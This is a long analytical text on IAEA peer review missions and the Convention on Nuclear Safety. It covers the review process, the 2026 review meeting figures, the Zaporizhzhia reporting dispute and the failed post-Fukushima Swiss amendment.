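The press release did not list the nine open recommendations. FANC's funding may be among them, because other governments also left it open when they reviewed Belgium under the Convention on Nuclear Safety. According to the convention's *Country Review Report for Belgium* (2026), the law allowed for state grants to FANC, but nobody had yet settled the practical arrangements.

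Britain showed the opposite pattern. World Nuclear News' *UK strengthens nuclear regulation, IAEA mission finds* reports that by the 2024 follow-up, Britain had closed 19 of the 24 recommendations from 2019 but only 10 of the 19 suggestions, and the IAEA team had added six new findings. The British nuclear regulator, ONR, reported in *IRRS report highlights progress in nuclear and radiation safety in the UK* (2024) that the team had closed all seven recommendations that concerned ONR. Both accounts are accurate because the five open recommendations were for other bodies, so a regulator's claim about itself may not hold for the whole country.

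A plan to act on a finding is not enough to close it. The IAEA's *Integrated Regulatory Review Service (IRRS) Follow-up Mission to the Republic of Latvia* (2024) records that the team closed 17 of 23 recommendations and 10 of 12 suggestions after five years. The Latvian authorities had an action plan for the rest, but the team kept those findings open until the work was done.

The IAEA warns at the front of its reports against ranking countries by such figures, stating that the number of findings is "in no way a measure" of a country's safety infrastructure. The warning is justified, since Latvia had five years between visits and Belgium less than three. The reviews also differ in scope. The Belgian team left decommissioning and waste provisions to a separate IAEA mission, ARTEMIS, which made ten more recommendations that December that are not in the IRRS report.

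### OSART missions to power plants

Operational Safety Review Team (OSART) missions look at how the operator runs a plant. The programme began in 1982 and had carried out 213 missions by May 2022, according to the IAEA brochure *Operational Safety Review Team (OSART)*.

Belgium had both kinds of mission at the same site within a few months. An OSART team spent 17 April to 4 May 2023 at the Tihange 3 reactor and made 14 findings, on matters such as maintenance backlogs and the number and duration of temporary equipment modifications. In June, the IRRS team visited Tihange to look at inspection and enforcement. The OSART experts returned in October 2024 and judged that the plant had resolved ten findings and made satisfactory progress on the other four.

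*IAEA highlights effectiveness of peer safety reviews*, published by World Nuclear News, describes an IAEA analysis of the whole programme. It found that operators had resolved or made satisfactory progress on more than 95 percent of issues by the follow-up, usually 18 months later. This is encouraging, but combining the two categories makes operators look better. Tihange 3 would score 100 percent on this measure, although it had fully resolved only 71 percent of its findings. After a 2014 mission to Borssele in the Netherlands, the IAEA made follow-up visits in 2016 and 2017, so some of the work there probably took more than two years.

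An OSART report is the better evidence for a claim about a particular plant, but it gives little information about the country's other plants. The Tihange 3 findings, for example, do not show how operators ran the reactors at Doel, Belgium's other nuclear power plant.

### The IAEA's review of itself

The IAEA also runs laboratories in Vienna, Seibersdorf and Monaco that use radioactive material, and one of its own staff regulates them. In 2023, Director General Rafael Grossi asked for an IRRS mission to examine this arrangement, and ten experts from ten countries carried it out from 30 September to 9 October 2024, World Nuclear News reported.

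The team concluded that the programme was well established, but recommended that the Agency develop a comprehensive safety policy and review whether its regulator had enough staff and money. The regulator needed to develop an inspection programme and formally adopt procedures for authorising work. The team also asked the Agency to consider formal arrangements to protect the regulator's independence.

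These are basic provisions of standards that bind the Agency itself. The Agency deserves credit for inviting criticism it could have avoided. But if the organisation that writes the standards had not finished putting them into practice, a small country's claim to follow all of them deserves some scepticism. (The review was not fully external either, since two IAEA staff members served on the team.)

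### Surveys of regulatory practice

Missions examine one country at a time. After Chernobyl, the IAEA tried to survey many countries at once by sending a 120-question questionnaire to 64 member states in July 1987. The questions followed the structure of its code on how governments should organise nuclear regulation. The IAEA (1988) counted 46 replies, two of which contained none of the requested information. Another 14 came from countries with no plans for nuclear power in the near future. The 30 countries left to analyse had about 98 percent of the world's operating power reactors.

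Of the 28 countries that answered a question about independence, 22 said their regulator was independent of the organisations that promoted nuclear power, as the code recommended. Three of the other six explained that their regulator also had a legal duty to promote nuclear power. In 26 of 29 countries, the law required or allowed the regulator to issue safety regulations. Fewer countries, 13 of 29, required public participation in licensing.

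The IAEA concluded that the basic role of the regulator seemed "generally in accordance" with the code, but that practices varied widely and a questionnaire alone could not show how closely they matched the code. This caution was sensible because governments were reporting on themselves. The IAEA also promised not to identify any country's answers, so outsiders could not check them. To get better evidence, it proposed, among other steps, sending experts to visit regulators and report to their governments in confidence.

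Later surveys are narrower. In 2016 the IAEA asked about the protection of pregnant workers in hospitals, which GSR Part 3 covers, and received anonymous answers from 182 people in 61 countries. That is an average of about three people per country, too few to establish how a whole country applies a standard.

The GAO, the US Congress's audit office, collected opinions on how effectively the IAEA had advised on safety in countries that asked for help with nuclear power. Of 31 respondents, 20 called the Agency very or somewhat effective, one called it somewhat ineffective and ten did not know. The respondents were judging the Agency's advice, so their answers do not measure whether countries follow the standards.

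### Choice, publication and the yardstick

Most governments host an IAEA review mission only if they choose to, so a list of host countries probably leaves out some of the countries with the weakest regulators.

The European Union is an exception because its nuclear safety directive requires members to complete a peer review every ten years. IRRS is their "preferred choice", according to NucNet's *The Key Role of the IAEA's Integrated Regulatory Review Service*. Dalton (2015) reported that every EU country with nuclear power plants would have hosted a mission by the end of that year. Even there, the visiting team cannot compel anyone to act on its advice. The IAEA's *Report of the Operational Safety Review Team (OSART) Mission to EPZ*, which covers the Borssele plant, offers its recommendations "for consideration by the responsible Dutch authorities".

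A government may also keep a report private, though some publish quickly. Japan received its latest report on 6 May 2026, and its Nuclear Regulation Authority had posted it within a week (*2026 IRRS mission report to Japan from IAEA*, 2026). For power plants, the IAEA's database of OSART results contains only "derestricted" missions, according to the World Association of Nuclear Operators' *Industry Guideline Pre Operational Safety Reviews* (2025), so averages calculated from it leave out the restricted ones.

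Where only a press release is available, its praise is nearly worthless as evidence, because IRRS teams praise different countries in much the same words. They commended Belgium for "strong commitment and professionalism" and Britain for "strong professionalism and commitment". In Spain the team leader was impressed by a "high degree of commitment and professionalism", according to World Nuclear News' *Spain has successfully enhanced regulatory framework, says IAEA*. The requests for change are more informative. In China, a team asked for better processes to keep rules and guides in line with the latest IAEA standards, as Nuclear Engineering International's *IAEA reviews China's nuclear safety framework* reported. That finding is useful because China kept its 2004 operating rule for so long.

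Reviewers also compare a country with the standards without testing whether the standards are good enough. Before the Fukushima accident, for instance, no reviewer could have cited Requirement 68 against a country whose plants lacked an alternate power source. One stated purpose of the Belgian mission did include giving feedback on how the standards work in practice, which may help the IAEA clarify an ambiguous paragraph.

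### Uptake and accidents

The missions, analyses and surveys above do not show whether countries that follow the standards have fewer accidents, which is the most important question about the standards. They record what governments and operators changed, but none compares accident rates before and after a country adopted a standard, or between countries that did and did not adopt it.

Severe reactor accidents are too rare for a simple comparison of accident counts. Suppose they happen once in every 5,000 years of reactor operation where the standards are ignored, and half as often where they are followed. The expected number of accidents in a decade would be 0.4 among 200 reactors that ignored the standards and 0.2 among 200 that followed them. The chance of a decade with no accident would be about 67 percent in the first group and 82 percent in the second. More often than not, neither group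 would have an accident, and a researcher would learn almost nothing from comparing them.

Countries that adopt the standards also differ from others in ways that affect safety. A rich country with experienced engineers is more likely to have both a capable regulator and well-maintained plants, and might have had few accidents under any rules. Following the same plants over time could reduce this problem, but many other things change at a plant in ten years.

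Minor events happen often enough to be counted, but a better regulator may record more of them. The team that reviewed the IAEA asked it to consider rating events at its laboratories on the International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale and reporting those at Level 2 or above to member states. If the IAEA does so, reported events could rise even as the laboratories become safer.

Hospitals are probably a better place than reactors to look for an effect, because there are many more patients than reactors to study and physicists can measure whether a radiotherapy machine delivers the intended dose. If Belgium makes independent calibration checks compulsory, a researcher could compare dose errors before and after the change, and compare the trend with one from a country whose rules stayed the same.

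## Running a peer review under the Convention on Nuclear Safety

Unlike an IRRS mission, a review under the Convention on Nuclear Safety (CNS) is compulsory for the parties. Every three years, each party must report on how it keeps its civil nuclear power plants safe and answer the other parties' questions. The reviewers work from documents and meet in Vienna without visiting any plants, and they cannot punish a country that does badly. Most governments wanted these limits when they negotiated the treaty.

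### Why the negotiators chose principles

In the early 1990s, the reactors that most worried Western governments were the older Soviet-designed ones in eastern Europe and the former Soviet Union. Many had no emergency core cooling or no structure to contain a radioactive release, and many were in countries without an effective regulator. GAO's *Nuclear Safety* (1993), published during the treaty negotiations, reports that American officials wanted these countries in the treaty and believed they would refuse to sign strict rules they could not meet.

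GAO interviewed representatives of 24 states. Of these, 21 wanted a treaty of general principles and opposed any international body to enforce it. They considered safety a national responsibility, and several said that turning technical standards into treaty language would be slow and difficult. An American official added that reactor designs varied too much for one detailed set of rules. The United States also argued that governments would agree only on the "lowest common denominator", so the treaty might demand less than many countries already did.

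The other three states had no nuclear power plants but had neighbours that did, and they wanted binding technical standards and an international regulator. Two of them rejected the American argument about the lowest common denominator, because Western countries already exceeded the proposed standards, which were meant to bring the worst reactors up to a minimum. They were right that a minimum does not stop anyone from doing better, but they had no good answer to the problem that the owners of the worst reactors could decline to join.

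Some states that opposed binding standards still wanted reviewers to use the IAEA's standards as a benchmark. The United States resisted this too, arguing that experience of running reactors mattered more in a review. The Convention's final text mentions international safety guidelines only in the preamble.

Diplomats adopted the treaty in June 1994. It needed 22 ratifications to take effect, including 17 from states with at least one reactor that had started up, according to the IAEA's *Convention on Nuclear Safety* (2019). Countries without reactors therefore could not bring it into force by themselves. The treaty took effect on 24 October 1996.

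The preamble calls the treaty an "incentive" convention without defining the term. Günther Handl, a professor of international law writing in the Nuclear Energy Agency's *Nuclear Law Bulletin No. 72* (2003), explains that it generally means a treaty that relies on the parties' enlightened self-interest and on regular peer review rather than control and sanctions. A government that wants its peers' approval, or dreads their questions, should have a reason to fix a problem before the next meeting, even though the treaty offers no money for doing so.

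### What the parties have to do

The safety duties are in Articles 6 to 19, which CNSC's *Overview of the Convention on Nuclear Safety* (2026), a presentation by the Canadian regulator's staff, lists by subject:

- **Articles 7 to 9** cover the legal framework, the regulatory body and the licence holder's responsibility for safety. The regulator must be separate from anyone who promotes nuclear energy.
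- **Articles 10 to 16** cover the priority given to safety, money and staff, human error, quality assurance, safety assessment, radiation protection and emergency plans.
- **Articles 17 to 19** cover siting, design and construction, and operation.

Article 6, on existing plants, addresses the problem that prompted the treaty. A state must urgently make all reasonably practicable improvements to a plant that needs them. If it cannot bring the plant up to an adequate level, it should plan to shut it down "as soon as practically possible", but the timing may take account of the country's energy supply and the social, environmental and economic effects. Handl calls such phrases "weasel words". Monica Washington, in *The Practice of Peer Review in the International Nuclear Safety Regime* (1997), reports that negotiators softened the language because some states said they could not afford to close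 reactors without compensation. A government with a dangerous reactor and no other source of electricity could run it for years and still argue that it was complying.

The IAEA safety standards have an indirect role. Paul Szasz, a lawyer whom Washington quotes, expected that a state that did not adopt them would have to explain to the reviewers how its own rules protected people at least as well. This resembles WENRA's comparison, except that WENRA's members had agreed on specific levels to compare against.

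### One cycle, with France under review

The latest cycle ended with the tenth review meeting in April 2026. The IAEA's *Summary Report* (2026), which the parties adopted on the last day, gives its timetable:

| Step | Date |
|---|---|
| Parties hold an organizational meeting | 5 September 2024 |
| Each party submits its national report | By 1 September 2025 |
| Parties send written questions and comments on one another's reports | By 15 December 2025 |
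| Each party answers in writing | By 16 March 2026 |
| Country groups and then the full membership meet | 13–24 April 2026 |

France's regulator, ASNR, prepared the French national report. Its staff then read other countries' reports and drafted questions and comments for more than 80 countries, according to ASNR's *10th Review Meeting of the IAEA Convention on Nuclear Safety* (2026). France received more than 240 questions in return, and ASNR's departments prepared the answers with the French plant operators it regulates.

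In the first week of the meeting, the parties split into seven country groups of 14. Each group mixed countries with large, small and no nuclear programmes. France's group included Japan, Finland and Egypt. ASNR's deputy head presented the French report on 17 April, and an executive from EDF, which runs the country's reactors, gave the operator's view. The discussion covered upgrades to old reactors, skills, and the recent reform of French nuclear oversight.

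The group then agreed on a country review report by consensus. Such a report can contain four kinds of finding:

- A **good practice** is a new or revised practice that contributes significantly to safety and could help other countries.
- An **area of good performance** is commendable work that does not go that far.
- A **challenge** is a difficult issue or weakness that the country has to work on and report on at the next meeting.
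- A **suggestion** is an improvement in how the country carries out its duties under the treaty.

Reviewers identified one good practice in France, which was the nuclear industry's plan to anticipate the need for skilled staff. They also identified nine areas of good performance, including bringing older reactors as close as possible to the safety level of new ones and using artificial intelligence to review the letters that follow inspections.

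ASNR also mentions two "key issues", which were probably the challenges. It has to review several reactor construction applications at once and take a position on whether existing reactors can run beyond 60 years. ASNR surely knew about both tasks before the meeting, so they are weak evidence that the 240 questions uncovered a problem.

In the second week, all the parties met to discuss common issues and adopt the summary report, again by consensus. The 2026 report lists five issues for parties to address next time but does not identify which countries handle them badly. The issues are staffing, extreme weather, artificial intelligence in safety work, emergencies during wars and natural disasters, and supply chains.

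### What the 2026 figures measure

The treaty had 81 parties in June 2017, according to World Nuclear News' *Greater transparency for nuclear safety convention*, and 98 by April 2026. The IAEA summary counts how many of them took part in each step:

| Measure | Count | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Parties that attended | 87 of 98 | 89% |
| Parties that attended and presented a report | 79 of 98 | 81% |
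| Parties that submitted a report on time | 74 of 98 | 76% |
| Parties that submitted no report | 13 of 98 | 13% |
| Parties that asked no written questions | 33 of 98 | 34% |
| Questions answered on time | 5,246 of 5,481 | 96% |
| Questions answered late | 156 of 5,481 | 3% |
| Questions never answered | 79 of 5,481 | 1% |

The 65 parties that asked questions sent an average of 84 each. Ukraine sent 276 while at war, and Canada sent 254. Many regulators therefore put real effort into the review, but a third of the parties asked no questions.

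None of the 13 parties without a report has a nuclear power plant, so the missing reports did little harm to the review of existing reactors. Liberia, for example, joined after the previous meeting and then neither reported nor attended. Some of these governments may lack the staff to write one. GAO's *Nuclear Safety* (2010) includes a survey that 32 of 64 parties completed. Almost half of the respondents said that a lack of resources had limited their ability to write a report, and more than three-quarters said it had kept them from sending people to every country group, because the groups meet at the same time.

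Two lapses by countries with reactor projects matter more. China, which has one of the world's largest reactor fleets, submitted its report late. Bangladesh, which was building its first plant, was one of three parties that answered none of their questions. Because the 96 percent rate counts every question equally, prompt answers from countries with long experience outweigh a newcomer's failure to answer.

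The country groups also recorded 164 challenges and 57 suggestions, or about two challenges and fewer than one suggestion per party that presented a report. They recorded 207 areas of good performance and 22 good practices, so positive findings slightly outnumbered challenges and suggestions, by 229 to 221.

None of these figures measures how safe the plants are. A country can answer promptly but evasively, and a challenge can be a large task that the country is already handling well. The number of questions a country receives does not reflect its level of risk either. Lithuania received 53 although it no longer has a nuclear installation, while France received only about four per reactor.

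Good practices are just as hard to compare. ONR (2026) reported that Britain received five, while France received one and Canada two. But the parties noted that the country groups had used different evaluation methods, despite checklists meant to make them consistent. Britain's higher count is therefore not reliable evidence that its reactors are safer than France's.

### Who may report on Zaporizhzhia

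Russian forces seized Ukraine's Zaporizhzhia nuclear power plant, the largest in Europe, in March 2022 and still held it when the review meeting took place. In its national report, Russia claimed that the plant had passed to Russian jurisdiction, according to *Convention on Nuclear Safety* (2026), a statement published by the EEAS, the European Union's diplomatic service. Every EU member except Hungary joined the statement, as did Euratom, and 11 other countries aligned themselves with it.

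The Convention makes each party responsible for the nuclear plants under its jurisdiction. If the other parties had accepted a Russian report on the Zaporizhzhia plant, they would have come close to accepting Russia's annexation of the region, which the UN General Assembly rejected in October 2022.

Britain argued in the *UK statement to the 10th Review Meeting* (2026) that under Article 4 only Ukraine may report on the plant. It said a report from a state that "neither lawfully owns nor regulates" an installation was not credible, and asked the meeting to reject it. Article 4 imposes a general duty to take the legal and administrative steps needed to carry out the treaty, and it does not mention disputed plants. Britain's conclusion therefore depends more on Ukraine's sovereignty than on the article's wording, but it is still the sounder reading, because otherwise a state could gain the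 right to report on a plant by capturing it.

Ukraine could not give the reviewers a full report on the Zaporizhzhia plant because its regulator has no access to the site. The European statement lists ten articles of the Convention that Russia prevents Ukraine from fulfilling there, including those on inspection, staffing and emergency plans. Russia controlled the plant but was not entitled to report on it. The IAEA has experts at the site who can provide independent information, but they are not part of the Convention's review.

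Under the treaty, disputes go to consultation at a meeting of the parties, not to a court. Decisions on substance at these meetings need consensus, so Russia could block a text that condemned it. ASNR reports that the situation in Ukraine took up a significant share of the discussion of the summary report. The final text states that one party could only partially fulfil its safety obligations because it had lost control of an installation "as a result of armed conflict". A footnote adds that some parties disagreed with the reporting on the plant.

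The passage names neither Ukraine nor Russia. It neither rejects Russia's claim, as Britain had asked, nor endorses it. Rafael Grossi, the head of the IAEA, had urged delegates to leave geopolitical disputes to other forums and concentrate on technical matters, but this was difficult because the parties could not agree on who regulated the plant.

### Which reactors count as a "nuclear installation"

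The treaty covers only land-based civil nuclear power plants. In 1993, 16 of the 24 governments that GAO interviewed favoured including other facilities, most often those for radioactive waste. The United States and six others preferred to cover only power reactors, partly because they posed the most serious risk and partly because a narrow treaty would be quicker to agree. The Joint Convention later dealt with waste.

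New designs have reopened the question of which reactors the Convention covers. A small modular reactor that generates electricity on land fits the definition, but a floating one does not. Russia has operated a floating plant in the Arctic since 2020. It is less clear whether a reactor that only supplies heat to a factory is a "power plant". France, Japan and Canada proposed that the parties discuss in depth which types of reactor to take into account.

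The parties agreed that a "thoughtful discussion" was needed. They asked the meeting's officers to consider letting the next organizational meeting discuss how to address the topic in the following cycle. This very cautious step leaves the definition unchanged for now. A wider definition would extend review to reactors that can be towed past other countries' coasts, but would also add work to a timetable that the summary report calls "already congested".

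A plant stops being an installation under the Convention once the operator has permanently removed all the nuclear fuel and stored it safely, and the regulator has approved a decommissioning plan. The last container of spent fuel was removed from Lithuania's Ignalina plant in April 2022, according to *Lithuania’s success in implementing the provisions of the Convention on Nuclear Safety* (2026) by VATESI, the Lithuanian regulator. VATESI therefore wrote mainly about emergencies, including a possible accident at the Belarusian plant near Lithuania's border.

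Even the existing definition, in Article 2(i), needed correcting because the French text did not match the versions in the other official languages. The IAEA circulated a proposed correction six days before the meeting.

### Peer pressure and politeness

Washington argued for peer review two years before the first review meeting, so she was predicting how it would work. She compared the process to science, where researchers who present poor data risk their colleagues' scorn and may lose grants and promotions. She expected governments to respond to similar pressure, and thought most would adopt the IAEA's standards instead of trying to write acceptable ones of their own. The comparison is weakest on the penalty, because delegates in Vienna may embarrass a regulator that submits a vague report, but they do not control its budget.

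Handl, who based his assessment on the first two meetings, was more cautious and declined to say whether the system was a success. He thought that repeated review could gradually turn non-binding IAEA standards into something close to law, as parties used them to judge one another's reports and returned to the same issues three years later. But he concluded that the system remained "hostage" to each party's goodwill, because any party could block a decision.

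Handl also quotes harsher judgments. Katia Boustany described nuclear treaties of this kind as the "art of legal 'evasion'". Winfried Lang argued that governments accept only other governments as judges, so they rarely condemn anyone. The American lawyer Carl Stoiber did not expect review meetings to find any individual party in breach. As far as governments have described them, the 2026 results fit that prediction. Britain, Canada and Lithuania each reported that reviewers had found it in compliance.

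The CNSC supports the peer review process, but its staff told their own commission in September 2026 that the review was "not always robust". For example, they said, countries sometimes draft their own challenges. A country can do this honestly, since its regulator knows its weaknesses best, but it can also choose a challenge that it expects to complete easily or one that supports a request for more money.

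Washington and Handl disagree, in effect, about how well the reviewers should know one another. Washington wanted small groups whose members served for long periods, because people care more about the opinion of colleagues they meet often. She also warned that too much camaraderie would lead reviewers to overlook problems. Handl welcomed the practice of moving countries between groups because it keeps them from becoming too friendly. GAO's *Convention on Nuclear Safety* reported in 1997 that groups of five or six countries were planned, but by 2026 each group had 14. The groups had five days for 79 presentations, so each heard two or three a day.

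Secrecy has a similar trade-off. About two-thirds of the parties in GAO's 2010 survey opposed letting the public observe review meetings, and some officials said confidentiality had made national reports more comprehensive. But a government has less to fear from a bad review if its voters never hear about it. Handl thought excluding non-governmental organisations could make the process less effective and less credible.

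The parties have become more open since then. In 2009, French officials suggested inviting the media to the opening and closing sessions, and in 2026 the media were invited and the sessions were webcast. National reports now go on the IAEA's public website 90 days after the meeting unless the country objects. In 2008, a country had to choose to post its report, and only 26 of 60 did. The country groups, where the questioning takes place, are still closed.

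Nearly all the parties that answered GAO's survey called the treaty very or somewhat useful for safety at home and worldwide. These parties operated 92 percent of the world's reactors, but they were rating a process they ran themselves. Half of them said that the lack of performance measures limited its usefulness. Stoiber had suggested tracking a few indicators, such as the number of unplanned reactor shutdowns. Such indicators would let reviewers see a trend instead of relying on a government's description, though operators might then hesitate to shut down a reactor when they should.

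Handl cites later research by Downs and Barsoom, with Kyle Danish, that gives a broader reason for doubt. They found that treaties that begin with modest duties and avoid enforcement had, on average, led to less growth in cooperation than other treaties. The soft design may not be the cause, because governments may choose it for the problems they find hardest to agree on. In 1994, the realistic alternative to the CNS was probably a stricter treaty that the countries most in need of it would not have joined.

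### Changes that followed a review

A convincing example of the review working would show that the reviewers raised a problem, that the country was not already planning to fix it, and that a change followed. The known cases meet only some of these conditions.

Representatives of China and Pakistan told GAO that the convention had helped make their countries' nuclear regulators more independent and effective. These changes are important because both countries were expanding nuclear power. But the representatives credited the convention in general, and GAO does not link the changes to a particular question or review meeting.

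In 2026, Canada's reviewers looked at four challenges from earlier meetings and closed two, after Ontario revised its nuclear emergency plan and the regulator improved its capacity to assess new technologies. The other two, about emergency guidance and coordination between federal departments, stayed open. This shows that the parties return to old problems, but it does not establish that the review caused Ontario to revise its plan.

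Contacts made in Vienna can also be useful. Russian officials told GAO that talks with Finland at review meetings had led the two countries to develop a better way for their plant operators to communicate. This supports the claim that the meetings help regulators learn from one another, but has little to do with embarrassment.

The clearest example of a country acting on a peer review question comes from the United States. After other parties asked about its report for the 2008 meeting, it agreed to discuss stricter radiation protection standards with state governments and licensees. The NRC's staff later proposed a lower dose limit for workers, though the ICRP's advice had also given them a reason to do so. Peer review helped get the subject discussed but did not outweigh domestic objections, and the commissioners rejected the lower limit in 2012.

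The parties can raise the point again when they next meet, from 9 to 20 April 2029. If the NRC has removed the ALARA principle from its rules by then, they can ask whether American practice still satisfies Article 15 on radiation doses.

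## Strengthening the convention after Fukushima

Japan was already a party to the Convention on Nuclear Safety (CNS) when three reactors at Fukushima Daiichi melted down in March 2011. In its 2010 report to the other parties, Japan had asserted that it "has ensured implementation of the CNS", according to *A Failed Effort to Toughen Nuclear Safety Standards* (Hibbs, 2015), an analysis for the Carnegie Endowment. Hibbs argues that, in retrospect, Japan had fallen short of the articles on independent regulation and safe siting, and that nobody could have made it comply. After the accident, some governments spent four years trying to give the treaty more force.

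### Compulsory reviews and the Action Plan

The parties already had a review meeting scheduled for 4 April 2011, less than four weeks after the accident. They agreed to meet again in 2012 to consider whether the treaty's provisions were still suitable. Meanwhile, Russia and Switzerland proposed making IAEA peer reviews and safety standards compulsory. Hibbs reports that China, India and the United States rejected this as an intrusion on their sovereignty.

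Yukiya Amano, then head of the IAEA, proposed a middle option in a June 2011 speech to a ministerial conference. Countries with nuclear power would agree to regular reviews by the Agency. The Agency could not visit all 440 of the world's reactors within a few years, so it would review one plant in ten, chosen at random, over about three years. Governments would consent in advance to a review of any of their plants, so no treaty would need to be amended. Operators would have an extra incentive to keep their plants safe because any plant could be selected.

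This would have meant about 15 reviews a year, roughly three times the average for the Agency's OSART missions to power plants since 1982. Each plant would have had a 10 percent chance of selection in each three-year round. If the draws were independent, its chance of at least one visit in 30 years would have been about 65 percent, which is a fairly mild threat. But governments would no longer have chosen which plants the reviewers saw, and that choice is a major weakness of invited missions.

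Reuters' *UN nuclear safety proposals weakened* (2011) describes how these proposals were weakened as the IAEA drafted its Action Plan on Nuclear Safety that summer. The Agency first dropped the random selection and the 10 percent target. The next draft still had countries "commit to periodically invite peer reviews", but the draft of 29 August only strongly encouraged them to "voluntarily host" the reviews. Diplomats told Reuters that the United States, India, Pakistan and China were among those stressing national responsibility, while France wanted stricter international action. One Western diplomat thought governments were losing interest as memories of the accident faded, less than six months after it happened.

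The Board of Governors approved the plan on 13 September. All 35 members voted for it, according to Kimball's *'Too weak'* (2011), even though Germany's envoy had expressed regret about the text a day earlier. Russia supported the voluntary version despite its earlier proposal. Eco-Business' *IAEA states back post-Fukushima nuclear safety plan* lists Germany, France, Switzerland, Singapore, Canada and Denmark among the disappointed states. According to Energy Daily's *Post Fukushima UN action plan approved*, Switzerland called the plan "a considerable step backwards" from what many states had wanted in June, and diplomats mainly blamed American pressure.

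However, the plan encouraged the parties to the CNS to look for ways to make the treaty more effective and to consider proposals to amend it, so the debate moved to their 2012 meeting.

### New guidance in 2012

The extraordinary meeting took place in Vienna from 27 to 31 August 2012. Peri Lynne Johnson, then the IAEA's legal adviser, described it the next year in the NEA's *Nuclear Law Bulletin*. The parties considered two sets of proposals, one to change the treaty and the other to change the guidance documents on writing and reviewing national reports.

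The guidance was much easier to change, because the parties can revise it by consensus and nobody has to ratify the result. Eleven of them, including Russia, Switzerland and the United States, had proposed revisions, and the meeting agreed on new versions within the week. Johnson explains that the parties preferred this route because they could agree on improvements and apply them sooner. Under the new guidance:

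- Each report should summarise what international review teams found in the country and what the country has done about it.
- It should explain how the country keeps its regulator independent, and cover accidents that affect several reactors at one site, as at Fukushima.
- A country planning its first plant should report on its preparations before construction starts.
- The summary of each review meeting should name the parties that submitted and presented reports.

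The new guidance also describes the IAEA's Fundamentals and Requirements as a basis for "what constitutes a high level of safety", and adds that countries "could" refer to them in their reports. This modestly reversed the outcome in 1994, when the United States resisted using the standards as a benchmark. But Johnson notes that each party can write its report as it wishes.

Russia and Switzerland also formally proposed amendments to the treaty. Russia wanted the text to refer to IAEA standards and to require regular safety assessments that led to upgrades. Switzerland wanted international reviewers to check regulators and plants against IAEA requirements. It also wanted to end the confidentiality of the debates and have countries publish their reports and the questions they received. The meeting set up a working group on the treaty's effectiveness, and both countries agreed to let the group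 examine their amendments.

The parties did agree, in one statement about plant design, that nuclear plants "should" be designed, built and operated to prevent accidents and, if one occurred, to mitigate its effects and avoid off-site contamination. They added that regulators should apply these objectives to find and make appropriate improvements at existing plants.

In December 2013 Switzerland proposed adding much the same words to Article 18 of the treaty, on design and construction, but with "shall" instead of "should". Governments that had accepted the idea as advice now had to decide whether to make it legally binding.

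### How the parties can amend the treaty

Article 32 of the Convention, in the text published by the IAEA, sets out the procedure:

1. A party sends its proposal to the head of the IAEA, who circulates it at least 90 days before a review meeting or an extraordinary meeting.
2. The meeting may adopt the amendment by consensus. If it cannot, a two-thirds majority of those present and voting may send the amendment to a diplomatic conference. At least half the parties must be present, and abstentions count as votes.
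3. The conference must meet within a year and make "every effort" to reach consensus. If that fails, it can adopt the amendment by a two-thirds majority of all parties, including those that stayed away.
4. The amendment takes effect 90 days after three-quarters of the parties have ratified it, and only for those that have done so. It takes effect later for any that ratify afterwards.

| Threshold | In 2015, with 77 parties | Today, with 98 parties |
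|---|---|---|
| Half the parties present | 39 | 49 |
| Two-thirds of all parties, to adopt without consensus | 52 | 66 |
| Three-quarters of all parties, to take effect | 58 | 74 |

Ratification now requires 74 parties, which is three-quarters of the 98 (73.5) rounded up. Euratom is one of the 98 parties but has no vote in addition to those of its member states, so the 66 votes needed for adoption would have to come from the other 97. If Euratom did not count towards ratification either, the threshold would be 73 of 97.

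Twenty-five parties could therefore block an amendment without opposing it, by failing to ratify it. A third of the parties asked no written questions in the 2026 review, which suggests that many of them would be slow to ratify. Under the SOLAS rules for sea transport, by contrast, silence counts as acceptance.

Article 32 also sets no minimum number of ratifications by countries with reactors, although the treaty itself needed 17 such ratifications to take effect. The IAEA's summary of the 2026 meeting counts 37 parties with nuclear power plants, including plants under construction or permanently shut down. The other 61 have none. If all 61 ratified an amendment, only 13 parties with plants would also have to ratify it, and the remaining 24 could decline. An amendment on reactor design could thus take effect while applying to few of the world's reactors.

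### The dispute over old reactors

At the review meeting in spring 2014, the parties could not agree on the Swiss proposal, but two-thirds of those voting sent it to a diplomatic conference. A government could vote for a conference merely to continue the discussion, so the result did not show that two-thirds supported the text.

Few governments had difficulty with the amendment's requirements for new reactors, according to Hibbs. The dispute was about existing ones. More than half of the world's 438 reactors were at least 30 years old, according to Bloomberg's *Swiss Abandon Nuclear-Safety Push Amid U.S.-Russian Opposition*. Countries with older plants, above all the United States, argued that the amendment would force them to close reactors they could not upgrade at a reasonable price, or in some cases at all. A modern plant may have a core catcher, for instance, a structure below the reactor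 vessel that holds and cools molten fuel. It is far easier to include one in a new design than to build one under a reactor running since the 1970s.

Hibbs explains that European regulators had for years required continual safety upgrades, which companies could afford because they sold electricity in regulated, monopolistic markets. American companies faced more competition, and their regulator relied more on cheaper measures that it considered effective. Bloomberg reported that, by some industry estimates, French companies were spending about four times as much on safety upgrades as American ones.

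It is unclear whether the Swiss amendment would have closed any plants, because it required only "appropriate" improvements and did not name any equipment. A strict regulator might have required everything a new plant would have, while a lenient one might have accepted whatever the operator had already planned. Some governments complained about this ambiguity, according to *International community adopts Swiss idea for improving nuclear power plant safety*, a statement by the Swiss regulator ENSI. Their complaint was fair, since a government should know what it is agreeing to, but the negotiators had ten months to define the word.

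Reactor vendors had interests at stake too. France's EPR and Russia's VVER-1000 had core catchers, while the American AP1000 was designed to keep molten fuel inside the reactor vessel. Hibbs reports that vendors urged their governments to make sure the new rules would not single out their designs as inadequate or favour a competitor's.

A second group of objections concerned ratification. Dahl's *US, Europeans row over post-Fukushima nuclear safety step* reports that the American government warned that the amendment would not take effect for many years and that some parties might never ratify it. A senior State Department official compared the proposal to putting a Ferrari engine into a Volkswagen, and said it would be divisive and "fundamentally damage" the convention. Russia and Canada also signalled opposition, although Canada had been among those disappointed by the Action Plan in 2011.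 Swissinfo carried a report that a Russian envoy had praised the American envoy for arguing against the Europeans, months after Russia annexed Crimea.

The worry about delay was realistic. In 2005, the parties to the Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material agreed on an amendment that two-thirds of them had to ratify, a lower threshold than the three-quarters in the CNS. It was still two ratifications short in April 2016, according to the Nuclear Security Summit 2016's *Status of the 2005 Amendment* (2016), and it took effect that May. The United States ratified it only on 31 July 2015, according to the IAEA's *United States Ratifies Key Nuclear Security Amendment* (2015). Less than six months earlier, US diplomats had helped defeat the Swiss proposal, partly on the ground that ratification took too long.

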